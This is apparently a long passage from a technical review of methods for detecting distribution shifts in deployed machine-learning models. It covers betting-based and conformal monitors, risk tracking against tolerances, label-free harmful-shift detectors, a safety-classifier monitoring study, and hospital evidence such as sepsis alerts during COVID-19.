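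The results on ImageNet-C were similar. With 1,000 stored images and a shift after 8,000 normal ones, the longest quiet period tested, the restarting method had a median delay of 51 images, compared with 245 for the method of Shaer and colleagues. Within 100 images of the shift, the restarting method had detected 82% of the corruptions, while the two older methods had detected none. The older methods were faster only when the shift came after 125 images, because they place no bets during a warm-up period and so lost little wealth before that shift. In the simulations, the restarting method was also about twice as fast at detecting a slow drift that began after 4,000 normal inputs.

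The restarting method's main practical drawback is the time and memory it needs. The faster of two programs took 43 seconds and 7.8 gigabytes of memory to process 12,000 inputs. Its memory use grows with the square of the number of inputs, so a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory can process only about 20,000. A service that receives 100,000 inputs a day would reach that limit in about five hours and would need an approximation.

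### Exact odds instead of a tax

Kuang and Xia get rid of the tax by working out exactly how errors in the reference sample affect later ranks. Their method, the predictive rank martingale, starts from the fact that m stored scores divide the scale into m + 1 gaps. If nothing has changed, the probability that the next score falls in gap j is

(1 + N_j)/(m + t),

where t is the position of the next input in the stream and N_j is the number of earlier new scores in that gap.

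Suppose there are four stored scores, with five gaps around them. The first new score has a 1/5 chance of landing in the top gap. If it does, that gap is probably wider than average, and the next score has a 2/6 chance of landing there too. After three in a row, the chance is 1/2. A gambler who bets at these odds cannot profit from an unrepresentative reference sample, because the odds already account for it.

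The odds also adapt to shifted scores, so the evidence per input fades. Kuang and Xia show that the expected gain from a given bet shrinks in proportion to 1/(m + t). The table gives approximate numbers of inputs needed to reach a wealth of 1,000 in the worked example, if every input is shifted and the gambler always makes the best bet:

| Stored inputs | Taxed bets (δ = 5%) | Bets at exact odds |
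|---|---|---|
| 500 | never | 5,800 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 850 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 600 |
| 10,000 | 900 | 480 |

With 500 stored inputs, the average evidence barely reaches the threshold, so many runs would never raise an alarm. Kuang and Xia's general limit for tests that don't know the source distribution caps the power here at 81% for that many inputs and a false-alarm probability of 0.1%.

The false-alarm guarantee holds on average over possible reference samples, so it may not hold for the one sample a hospital keeps using. However, Kuang and Xia prove that no useful test can have a guaranteed low false-alarm probability for every reference sample and every source distribution. Shaer and colleagues avoid this limit by excluding a fraction δ of reference samples from their guarantee.

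The largest difference between the methods appeared with very small reference samples. Kuang and Xia used the entropy of a classifier's predictions on CIFAR-10 photographs, with 15 severe corruptions and ten random splits of the data. The table shows how many corrupted images each method needed to detect 80% of the shifts:

| Stored images | Exact odds | Standard conformal test | Taxed bets |
|---|---|---|---|
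| 20 | 28 | 176 | not reached in 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

Shaer and colleagues recommend about 500 stored inputs, so these samples are far smaller than their method was designed for. With 1,000 stored inputs, exact odds needed only 10% to 23% fewer inputs than taxed bets when the simulated data drifted steadily or shifted by at least one standard deviation.

Those simulations included a shift of two standard deviations after 4,000 normal inputs. Liu and colleagues' restarting method detected that shift with a median delay of 30 inputs, 75% shorter than the 122 for taxed bets. The two new methods have not been compared directly, but restarting seems to matter more for late shifts, while exact odds seem to matter more for small reference samples and weak signals.

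A bet on the average rank misses changes that make high and low ranks equally more common. Kuang and Xia therefore add a second bet, on how far each rank lies from the middle. They simulated three symmetric changes, one of which raised the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5. After 1,000 inputs, all the tests based on the average rank had almost no power, while the second bet detected nearly every shift. Dividing the starting wealth equally between the two bets leaves at least half the wealth that the better bet would have reached alone, and the combination detected shifts nearly as fast as the better bet in most simulations.

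### Monitors that learn what to watch

All the methods described so far require the designer to choose a score before monitoring starts. Zhou and colleagues let the monitor revise its score as data arrive. Before each new input, the monitor estimates when a shift might have begun and trains a small classifier to tell the inputs before that point from those after it. It then applies the classifier to the new input and a stored calibration set. The gambler wins if the new input's score is higher than the calibration average.

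This bet is at least approximately fair as long as the monitor does not train the classifier on the calibration set. If nothing has changed, the classifier has learned only chance differences, and the next input is no more likely to show them than the stored inputs are.

Zhou and colleagues tested several versions of this monitor with only 30 calibration examples. One trained its classifier on embeddings. Another used yes-or-no questions from GPT-4.1-mini, a language model that described each input in key phrases and generated questions about the phrases whose frequency seemed to have changed. An ensemble averaged the evidence from both. The researchers compared these versions with monitors that used fixed scores, such as an input's distance from the centre of the calibration data.

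| Stream | Change | Fastest practical monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rise from 52% to 88% | Questions, then ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | Ensemble, then questions |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | Ensemble, then questions |
| Clinical notes | The AI system that drafts the notes is updated | Ensemble and embeddings |

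For the reviews, the language model soon generated the question of whether a review mentions the restaurant's ambiance. The monitor was then only slightly slower to detect the shift than one that used the true difference between the old and new embeddings, which an operator would not know in advance.

A fixed monitor for detecting mentions of ambiance was surprisingly slow. It measured how closely each review's embedding matched a direction that the researchers defined with a few sample texts. Knowing what will change is evidently not enough if the score represents it badly. The same approach worked better for yellow bills, where it was about as fast as the monitor that learned from embeddings.

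These artificial changes were very large. A gambler who knew which attribute to watch and could read it perfectly would reach a wealth of 1,000 after about 23 reviews, 13 photographs for the yellow bills, or 7 for the white crowns. The size of the changes may explain why all the learning monitors performed about equally well on white crowns, and it helps explain why 30 calibration examples were enough. The share of 30 normal reviews that mention ambiance has a standard error of 9 percentage points, which is small compared with the 36-point rise. A 5-point rise would be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

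The clinical notes are the most realistic test because the change was a real software update. At the University of California, San Francisco, an AI system drafts notes of medical visits and doctors edit them. Zhou and colleagues built streams from rheumatology notes written in the 60 days before and after a known update. Every learning monitor detected the change substantially faster than the fixed ones. Embeddings did better than questions, probably because the update changed the drafts' overall structure and length, which affects many features a little. A few yes-or-no questions work better when only one or two attributes change.

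The questions were still the most useful guide to what had happened. They showed that doctors were now less likely to restructure a draft or remove redundant material from it. Many of the rheumatologists said the update had improved the notes' structure and reduced unnecessary information, so the shift the monitors detected was largely an improvement. Zhou and colleagues caution that a language model may identify something that merely accompanies the cause of a shift.

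### Monitoring safety classifiers

A safety classifier estimates the probability that a message to a chatbot is harmful, and its operators rarely learn quickly whether it was right. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a simple monitor on four such classifiers. The monitor uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare a window of the latest 100 or 200 scores with a window of the same size from the start of the stream. The experiment covered five types of shift, with 20 random streams for each combination of classifier, shift and window size, for a total of 800 runs.

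The monitor raised an alarm after the shift in 91.5% of runs. Leong also ran each stream without the shift and counted a detection only if the monitor raised no alarm in that run, which lowered the figure to 86.8%. With windows of 100, the average delay was 39.7 inputs.

That speed shows how strong the shifts were. After 40 shifted inputs, 60% of the window is still normal, so even if every shifted score were higher than every normal one, the expected gap between the window and the reference would be only 0.40. Leong notes that the reference prompts were benign and the shifted ones mostly harmful, so the monitor may have reacted to an increase in harmful prompts, which the classifiers could have handled correctly. The experiment did not measure whether accuracy fell.

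False alarms were harder to control. Leong set each alarm threshold so that about 3% of 50 streams without a shift exceeded it. On 200 further streams per classifier, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%. This may be partly because such a threshold depends on only the one or two most extreme of the 50 streams. A betting test for recent changes kept the rate at or below 1.0% for every classifier without separate tuning, although Leong does not prove that it would do so indefinitely.

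The Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor's false-alarm rate was 5.4 times as high on more varied traffic meant to resemble real use. Recalibrating on representative traffic fixes this, but the operator must first collect such traffic and make sure it doesn't already contain a shift.

Leong also found that a comparison between detectors can be misleading if they receive different reference data. A betting test seemed better than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor when few inputs had shifted, but only because the betting test had 500 reference scores and the other monitor had 100 or 200.

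The evidence for tuning each monitor separately is weak. The classifier with the shortest delay varied with the type of shift, and the interaction between classifier and shift type explained 18.6% of the variation in delay among runs with a usable delay. That figure fell to 2% or 3% when Leong accounted for the excluded runs.

After an alarm, Leong's system tries to adapt as well as warn the operator. It uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels and aims to include the correct one at a chosen rate, called the coverage. If the set doesn't contain exactly one label, the system abstains. To restore coverage after a shift, it gives more weight to the stored examples that most resemble the new inputs, using a logistic regression that separates old embeddings from new ones.

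For three of the four classifiers, this step failed without any visible error. The embeddings had so many dimensions that the regression could separate old examples from new ones perfectly. It therefore classified every stored example as completely unlike the new inputs and gave them all the same minimum weight, which is equivalent to no reweighting. Reducing the embeddings to 32 principal components raised coverage by 33 percentage points for the Llama Guard classifier and by 20.5 points for ShieldGemma. Leong measured this improvement only for a shift over time. The failure illustrates that a shift can be so easy to detect that the old data are of little use in correcting for it.

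### What simulated streams leave out

Apart from the clinical notes, most of these experiments changed every input at once or applied the same drift to all of them. If a shift of one standard deviation affects only a tenth of the inputs, it moves the average rank by 0.026 instead of 0.26. This is below the tax rate of 0.039 in the simulations with 1,000 stored scores, so neither the method of Shaer and colleagues nor the restarting version could be expected to detect the shift. A gambler betting at exact odds could detect it, but would need about 2,800 inputs to reach a wealth of 20, even with the best possible bets.

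The simulations of late shifts also assume that normal inputs are independent and come from the same distribution as the reference sample. In the earlier example of correlated inputs, each day's scores shared a component with a standard deviation of 0.1. This typically moves the day's average rank by about 0.03, even without a lasting shift. A tax rate of 0.039 would absorb most such movements. With exact odds, they would count as evidence, and if the reference sample were large, a single busy day could cause a false alarm. The tax therefore has a benefit in real streams that simulations with independent inputs cannot show.

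The clinical notes came from a real hospital, but the researchers constructed these streams too. Drawing notes from before and after an update preserves the change itself, but not necessarily the order in which doctors wrote the notes or any gradual change in how they edited them. The researchers also knew the update's date, so they could choose calibration notes from before it. Hospital staff often do not know the date because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, suppliers frequently update these products without announcing it.

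## Experiments on telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

A harmful shift worsens the model's performance by more than a stated tolerance. Most of the tests described so far check only whether the distribution has changed, not whether the model now makes more mistakes. In very large samples, they raise alarms for trivial changes.

### A large shift that does little damage

Suppose a model decides from one measurement whether patients are ill. The measurement follows a bell curve with mean 2 among ill patients and −2 among healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The developers chose the cut-off that gave the fewest errors on data from a specialist clinic where 70% of patients were ill. A general practice where 30% of patients are ill then starts using the model.

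*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* uses the same curves and class frequencies as an example of a harmless label shift. The table shows the error rates they imply, along with a second version in which the two curves are closer together:

| | Means of 2 and −2 | Means of 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as ill at the clinic | 70% | 73% |
| Flagged as ill at the practice | 32% | 47% |
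| Error rate at the clinic | 2.1% | 13.9% |
| Error rate at the practice | 3.0% | 22.1% |

In the first version, a monitor that tracks the share of flagged patients needs only about 30 patients to reach the usual target of 90% power at a false-alarm probability of 0.001. But the error rate rises by only 0.9 percentage points, so a monitor that allows a two-point rise in error should not raise an alarm. In the second version, the error rate rises by 8.2 points even though the share of flagged patients changes less, so ranking the two shifts by the change in predictions would wrongly make the first look more harmful.

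Confirming that the first shift is harmless is much harder than detecting it. Even if the clinic's error rate is known exactly, it takes about 2,600 labelled patients to show that the practice's rate is less than two percentage points higher. This assumes 90% power and a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a shift that raises the error rate by exactly two points.

The verdict also depends on how the operator measures harm. A rise from 2.1% to 3.0% is a relative increase of 43%, so the same shift would count as harmful under a relative tolerance of 20%. But the model is no worse for either kind of patient. It misses 1.3% of ill patients and wrongly flags 3.7% of healthy ones in both places, and the overall error rate rises because the practice has a larger share of healthy patients.

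### Whether harmless shifts deserve an alarm

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should raise an alarm only when a chosen measure of error has clearly risen by more than the tolerance. Unnecessary alarms cause delays and make a model more expensive to run. Vovk and colleagues instead propose retraining once there is enough evidence that the data are no longer exchangeable.

The main argument for reporting every shift is that labels come too late. Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applications a day and learns after a year which loans went bad. A shift that raises the error rate by five points causes about 18,000 extra errors before the first affected loan has a known outcome. An input monitor might raise an alarm within days. Luo and colleagues warn that performance can also collapse suddenly after a long drift. Once the inputs have changed, the accuracy measured on the old data may no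 longer apply, so there may be no evidence of harm only because the labels haven't arrived.

Much of this disagreement depends on what happens after an alarm. If someone labels a few hundred extra inputs, a false alarm wastes little work, so any clear shift can justify raising an alarm. The hospital needs evidence of harm before it switches off the model.

### Comparing the error rate with a tolerance

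Podkopaev and Ramdas track the model's risk, which is its average loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, the risk is the error rate. Other loss functions also work if their values have a known upper limit.

Nobody knows the true risk on the source data, R_S, or in deployment, R_T. From labelled source data, the monitor calculates an upper bound U, which falls below R_S with probability at most δ_S. From labelled deployment data, it calculates a lower bound L_t and updates it as labels arrive. The probability that L_t ever exceeds R_T, at any time, is at most δ_T. The monitor raises an alarm when

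L_t > U + ε,

where ε is the tolerance.

False alarms are rare because they can occur only if at least one of the bounds is wrong, which has a probability of at most δ_S + δ_T. If the shift is harmless, then R_T ≤ R_S + ε. If both bounds are also correct, then L_t ≤ R_T ≤ R_S + ε ≤ U + ε, and there is no alarm. This argument holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift, and however long the monitor runs.

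The two bounds make the monitor slower to react than the tolerance suggests. One simulation used 1,000 labelled source examples and a tolerance of five points, and U was about 2.5 points above the measured source risk. The true source error rate works out at 12.7%, so the lower bound had to pass about 20% to trigger an alarm. A rise in the error rate to 19% would be harmful, but the monitor would probably never raise an alarm, however many labels it received.

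A tolerance of two points therefore requires a large source sample. With Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't account for how much the losses vary, it takes about 60,000 labelled source examples to bring U within half a point of the measured risk (for δ_S = 5%). When the error rate is about 2%, the losses vary little, and a normal approximation gives about 2,100 examples. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds that use the variance detected more harmful shifts, and sooner.

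Experiments on images show that how bad a change looks can be a poor guide to how much it harms a model. Researchers blurred handwritten digits, drew zigzags across them or moved them within the frame, then tested whether a small network's error rate rose by more than a tolerance of 10%. Moving the digits arguably looked like the mildest change, but only it was consistently harmful.

In a second experiment, the model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the sets were meant to include the correct label 90% of the time. A drop of more than five points in that rate counted as harmful. Of three levels of fog, only the heaviest was consistently harmful, and fog did less harm when the researchers made the sets larger. So the same shift in the images can be harmful or harmless depending on how the model is used.

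The researchers also ran conformal test martingales on two slow drifts, using a classifier built for data in which 25% of examples belonged to one class. That share rose from 10% to 45% in the first drift and from 50% to 85% in the second. The calculated error rate averages about 13% over the first drift and 24% over the second, but the martingales behaved much the same in both, even though their score used the correct labels and fell when the classifier did badly. This is probably because martingales compare new data with earlier data from the same stream, and in the second drift the classifier was already doing badly on the earlier data.

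Risk tracking can be slow to detect late shifts. When the distribution can keep changing, R_T becomes the average risk over all inputs since deployment. If the error rate jumps by 10 points after 10,000 normal inputs, this average passes a two-point tolerance only after another 2,500 inputs, even before allowing for uncertainty. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention starting a new test at every input as a remedy, as e-detectors do, but this gives only the weaker guarantee of a long average run length.

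### Betting that the current risk is too high

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the risk at each moment instead of its average since deployment. The operator sets a limit r on the risk, and an imaginary gambler bets that the model exceeds it. After each labelled input with loss z, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

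1 + λ(z − r),

where λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1/r. If the risk never exceeds r, no bet can make a profit on average. By Ville's inequality, an alarm at a wealth of 1/δ then has a probability of at most δ of ever being false.

Suppose the limit on the error rate is 10% and λ is 10/9. Each error doubles the wealth, and each correct prediction reduces it by 11%. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.889, or 1. An alarm with δ = 10% requires a wealth of 10. If the error rate rises to 20%, the wealth reaches that level after about 52 labelled inputs. If it rises only to 12%, this takes about 1,100 inputs, even with the best bets.

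The guarantee doesn't require independent inputs or a particular kind of shift. It also doesn't use a source sample, so there is no upper bound U to slow the monitor down. But the operator must choose an absolute limit. If the limit is meant to be two points above the source risk, any error in the estimate of that risk becomes an error in the limit.

Timans and colleagues tried the method on three streams. In the first, photographs of house numbers gradually replaced photographs of the everyday objects that a classifier had been trained to recognize, and the loss counted both missed outliers and normal photographs wrongly flagged as outliers. The second contained satellite images from the five years after a model's training data ended. The third contained measurements from a ship's gas turbine as its compressor wore out. The limit and the permitted false-alarm probability were both 10%.

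For comparison, a simple monitor raised an alarm as soon as the average observed loss exceeded the limit. Each experiment covered a range of settings for the model's decision threshold, with 50 runs. The table shows average delays in labelled inputs:

| Stream and inputs used | Betting | Simple average | Settings where the simple average raised too many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, all past inputs | 563 | 408 | 4% |
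| House numbers, last 50 | 349 | 77 | 71% |
| Satellite images, last 365 | 239 | 137 | 3% |
| Satellite images, last 50 | 239 | 101 | 6% |
| Turbine, all past inputs | 1,416 | 1,373 | 0% |
| Turbine, last 50 | 394 | 146 | 9% |

The betting monitor raised no false alarms in any of these settings. The simple average looks faster partly because a false alarm before the shift counts as a negative delay.

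The table also shows why the choice of past inputs matters. A gambler who sets each bet from the average loss over all past inputs bets nothing while that average is within the limit. If the error rate is 5% for 10,000 inputs and then jumps to 15%, the average passes 10% only after another 10,000 inputs, and until then the gambler bets little or nothing. Using only the last 50 inputs cut the delay on the turbine data by almost three-quarters without weakening the false-alarm guarantee.

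In these experiments, each correct label arrived straight after the prediction, which is plausible for a turbine with sensors but not for a loan. Larger batches of labels shorten the delay but do not reduce the amount of labelling. With ten labelled inputs per step, the average delay on the house numbers fell from 355 steps to 210 (using the last 200 steps), but the number of labels required rose from 355 to 2,100.

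### Correcting synthetic labels with a few true ones

Labelling a small share of the inputs is often affordable. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine a few true labels with many synthetic ones from a second model. The estimated risk is

risk on unlabelled inputs, using synthetic labels + (true risk − synthetic risk) on labelled inputs.

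Suppose the synthetic labels give an error rate of 6% on the unlabelled inputs. On the labelled inputs, they give 5%, but the true rate is 8%. The synthetic labels therefore understate the error rate by three points, so the corrected estimate for the unlabelled inputs is 9%.

The estimate is correct on average even if the second model is very inaccurate, because the labelled inputs reveal its bias. The monitor then uses the same kind of bounds as Podkopaev and Ramdas. The false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the synthetic labels, which affects only the speed of detection. If the second model is poor, the monitor can use earlier data to calculate a lower weight for its labels.

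With 15 unlabelled inputs for every labelled one, the best weight reduces the variance of the estimate by 60% if the correlation between the true and synthetic losses is 0.8, but by only 23% if it is 0.5. Part of this gain is lost because the corrected estimate from a single step can fall below 0 or above 1, so the method has to allow for a wider range of values.

The combined monitor brought modest gains in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues added increasing noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step. The true risk passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels did so at about step 800. A monitor without any true labels had not raised an alarm by the end of the stream. In a second experiment, a small language model began to receive questions that were too hard for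 it. The risk passed the limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that used only true labels did so at about step 530.

Better synthetic labels led to earlier alarms. With the adjustable weight, the average alarm came at step 450 when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels and at step 509 when a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, did. When the monitor always gave the smaller model's labels full weight, the average alarm came at step 528, and the labels brought almost no benefit. The image experiment and, by default, the others allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, so an operator who wants a stricter guarantee can expect longer delays.

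The correction works only if the labelled inputs are a random sample of the current ones. If doctors label mainly the doubtful cases, the measured bias reflects mainly those cases. Labels that arrive a year late give the bias on last year's data, so a concept shift since then could go unnoticed.

### Predicting the model's errors without labels

When no labels arrive in time, a monitor can try to predict which inputs the model gets wrong. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model on labelled source data to estimate the first model's error on each input. This can be easier than predicting the correct label, because a model's errors may be concentrated in a recognisable group. One of their examples is a face classifier that does badly on men with blond hair.

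The error estimates are usually too inaccurate to average. In experiments on four tabular datasets, they explained less than 30% of the variation in the true errors. The researchers therefore use them only to separate inputs with large errors from the rest. On labelled source data, they choose one cut-off for the true error and another for the estimated error, aiming to catch as many large errors as possible while keeping the share of wrong flags below 20%.

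Suppose the monitor flags 10% of source inputs, correctly flagging 8% that have large errors and wrongly flagging 2% that do not. In deployment, it flags 15% of inputs. If it still wrongly flags at most 2%, it must correctly flag at least 13%, compared with 8% before. The monitor raises an alarm when this increase exceeds the tolerance plus the statistical uncertainty.

The argument assumes that wrong flags do not become more common. This assumption fails if the new inputs look difficult but the model handles them well, and then all five extra points could be wrong flags. Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held in only about half of their shifts. When it failed, wrong flags often increased by less than one percentage point. A monitor with a two-point tolerance could allow for such an increase, but with the zero tolerance used in the experiments, the increase can eventually cause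 a false alarm.

The researchers created 7,273 shifts in the four datasets by removing some groups from the training data and gradually bringing them back. Their monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A version that averaged the estimated errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

These figures depend on what counts as harm. The researchers gave each method the true errors and called a shift harmful if the method then raised an alarm. By that standard, 2,971 of the shifts increased the share of large errors, but only 1,218 increased the average error. The 83% may therefore not apply for an operator who cares about the average.

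The method was more conservative on US census data. In this experiment, models predicted whether people in one state earned more than $50,000 and then received data from other states and years. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts, after an average of about 430 inputs, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false.

Like any monitor without labels, even an excellent error estimator cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

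### Disagreement among plausible models

Another sign of a harmful shift is that several models fit the training data equally well but disagree on the new inputs. Such disagreement means that the training data do not determine the right answers for those inputs. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) base a monitor called D3M on this idea in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*.

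D3M replaces the last layer of a neural network with one that gives a probability distribution over its outputs. For each window of inputs, it draws many alternative sets of predictions from this distribution, measures how often each set differs from the model's usual predictions, and keeps the highest disagreement rate. Before deployment, it does this on many windows of normal data and stores the rates. A new window raises an alarm if its rate is above, for example, the 90th percentile of the stored rates. After deployment, D3M needs neither the training data nor retraining.

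The table compares D3M with black-box shift detection and with Detectron, an earlier method that trains new models to disagree on the new inputs. It shows the share of harmful shifts detected at a permitted false-alarm probability of 10%:

| Data | Inputs | D3M | Detectron | Black-box shift detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 10 | 38% | 24% | 13% |
| | 50 | 69% | 82% | 46% |
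| New photographs resembling CIFAR-10 | 10 | 40% | 37% | 7% |
| | 50 | 74% | 83% | 12% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 10 | 89% | 97% | 16% |
| | 50 | 99% | 96% | 87% |

D3M comes close to Detectron in most rows with far less computation. However, its results on the heart disease records varied greatly across ten repetitions, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for windows of 50. An operator who trains the system once might get a monitor that is much better or worse than average. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this noise and note that D3M needs careful tuning.

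The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct labelling rule has not changed. If that rule is one of the plausible models, any rise in the deployed model's error rate must also increase its disagreement with that rule. Disagreement among plausible models can also rise without more errors, because they can disagree about inputs that the deployed model gets right.

Nguyen and colleagues offer a condition under which more disagreement implies more errors, but it gives no assurance that a D3M alarm means harm. Disagreement with some plausible model must rise by at least 2(κ + e), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs and e is a limit on the models' source error. The probability of any event, including a disagreement between two given models, can change by at most κ, so the condition cannot be met unless κ and e are both zero.

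Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M can also miss a harmful shift at any sample size. Suppose the deployed model is mediocre and one plausible model already disagrees with it on 20% of normal inputs. After a harmful shift, another model's disagreement rises from 5% to 15%. The largest disagreement has not risen, so the monitor has little or no power. This is less likely with a more accurate deployed model, because plausible models can then disagree with it on fewer normal inputs.

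Amoukou and colleagues found that Detectron's main weakness was false alarms. They compared it with their own method on health survey data in which the first 1,300 inputs contained no shift. Detectron raised a false alarm in 66% of tests on the first 100 inputs and in 88% of tests on the first 1,000. With 2,000 inputs, it detected 96% of harmful shifts, but 61% of its alarms were false. Their own method detected 40% of harmful shifts with 2,000 inputs, and 2% of its alarms were false. With about 8,600 inputs, it detected 74%, and 4% of its alarms were false.

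Amoukou and colleagues note that a disagreement detector can react to harmless shifts, but this cannot explain alarms on data with no shift. A correctly calibrated test should rarely raise such alarms, so the calibration may have gone wrong in their comparison. The result is therefore only weak evidence against disagreement methods in general.

The three benchmarks used to measure D3M's detection rates contain only harmful shifts, so they don't test whether it ignores harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on hospital records, using a model that predicted whether patients would die within 14 days. When they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data with growing shares of other age groups, its performance fell, and D3M and the other monitors raised alarms. On records from later years, where the model's performance barely changed, D3M raised few alarms.

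## Evidence from hospitals and other deployed systems

In a simulation, the researcher chooses when the shift starts and what causes it, whereas in hospital records several things often change at once. The inputs in these records are also correlated, because patients stay for days or come back. Shifts in the records can also have causes that nobody thought to simulate, such as a pandemic that changes the mix of patients and empties a third of the beds.

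### A sepsis alert during the first wave of COVID-19

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that staff can treat better if they recognise it early. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial product, scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when a score is high. In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses reported receiving too many.

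Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. The table counts weeks from each hospital's first COVID-19 case:

| Week | Patients per day | Alerts per day | Alerts per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight weeks before | 10,194 | 921 | 9.0 |
| First | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4 |
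| Second | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6 |
| Third | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2 |
| Fourth | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5 |
| Fifth | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8 |

The alert rate rose a week before the number of alerts did, because hospitals were cancelling elective surgery and had fewer patients. The rate's standard deviation over the eight earlier weeks was 0.43 percentage points. In the second week, the rate was 3.6 standard deviations above average, while the number of alerts was normal. In the third week, the rate was 14 standard deviations above average and the number of alerts was 2.9 above.

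Michigan paused its alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient was hospitalized. A monitor tracking the alert rate might have warned one or two weeks earlier. This estimate benefits from hindsight and from pooling data from 24 hospitals. A single hospital has fewer patients, and Wong and colleagues found that the changes varied more among small hospitals.

The same figures show how much correlation matters. Each earlier week contained about 71,000 patient-days. If these had been independent, the weekly rate would have had a standard deviation of only 0.11 points. The actual variation corresponds to an effective sample size of about 4,400. A monitor designed on the assumption of independence would have raised an alarm in an ordinary week before the pandemic, when the rate was 9.6%, because under that assumption 9.6% is five standard errors above the average.

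It is less clear how many of the extra alerts were wrong. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call them spurious and argue that COVID-19 changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be a concept shift. Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy. They note that the remaining patients were sicker on average, and that even correct alerts can overwhelm staff.

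### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken from 2016 to 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. A classifier looked for 14 findings in each image, and a program extracted the correct labels from the radiologists' reports.

Their main monitor combined an autoencoder's 512-number code for each image with the classifier's 14 outputs. It used MMD to compare 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier period, with a 30-day gap between them. When too few patients came for X-rays in early 2020, the researchers lengthened the periods until each had 500 images. A live monitor would have had to wait for those images, so the event that changed the data would also have delayed detection of the change.

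The monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both with a delay. This design makes some delay unavoidable, because a 30-day period that begins just before a wave contains many ordinary images.

The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, stayed almost flat throughout. Kore and colleagues rightly conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect changes in the data. But the flat AUROC doesn't show that the classifier was still safe to use. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUROC could not measure whether the classifier failed to recognise it.

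The p-values are not corrected for repeated testing. Testing once a month with a 5% false-alarm probability would produce about three false alarms in five years, even if the data never changed. The COVID-19 result is unlikely to be a false alarm because radiologists could see the change themselves, but that also means they would have learned little from the alarm.

Kore and colleagues also kept only images from the ten most common X-ray devices, which took about 98% of the images. A live monitor would also receive the other 2%, and those rarer devices could plausibly cause false alarms.

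### Changes in the mix of patients

In a second set of experiments, Kore and colleagues replaced part of a sample of 4,000 images with images from one group of patients, then compared the altered sample with another 4,000 images that had the usual mix. A 5% increase means they replaced 5% of the images.

The monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30% increase to detect a change in patients aged 65 and over. Kore and colleagues see a hint of inequity in such differences and say that the cause is unclear. The groups' starting shares may explain part of the difference. Replacing 5% of patients with young adults raised young adults' share from 6% to 10.7%, while the same replacement with older patients raised their share only from 62% to 63.9%. If a monitor could read the age group from each image, the first change would provide about 20 times as much evidence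 per image as the second.

This does not explain every result. The monitor was better at detecting an increase in inpatients than in outpatients, even though inpatients made up 57% of the total and outpatients 19%.

Sample size had a large effect. When the researchers increased the share of men, the p-value never fell below 0.1 with samples of 500, but with 4,000 images it fell below 0.05 at a relative increase of 40%, such as from 50% to 70%.

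The Ontario dataset averages 131 usable images a day, so even this busy hospital system would need about a month to collect 4,000 images. A large radiology company that takes 1,000 chest X-rays a day would need four days, and a clinic that takes 20 a day would need 200 days. The clinic could test smaller samples more often, but it would then detect only larger shifts.

### Hidden subgroups in retinal images

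Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, examined a change that is harder to detect, in which no single image is unusual. They used 130,486 retinal photographs from several hospitals in California and a model that grades diabetic eye disease. To simulate a shift, they drew all the new images from one subgroup of the original patients, as might happen if a hospital with mostly older cameras bought the model.

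The most successful monitor was a classifier that learned to tell old images from new ones. The table shows how often it detected three shifts after training on 1,000 images from each distribution, with a false-alarm probability of 5%:

| Images tested | Only lower-quality images | Only patients with other eye diseases | Only women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 36% | 6% |
| 50 | 47% | 97% | 4% |
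| 100 | 81% | 100% | 8% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% | 4% |

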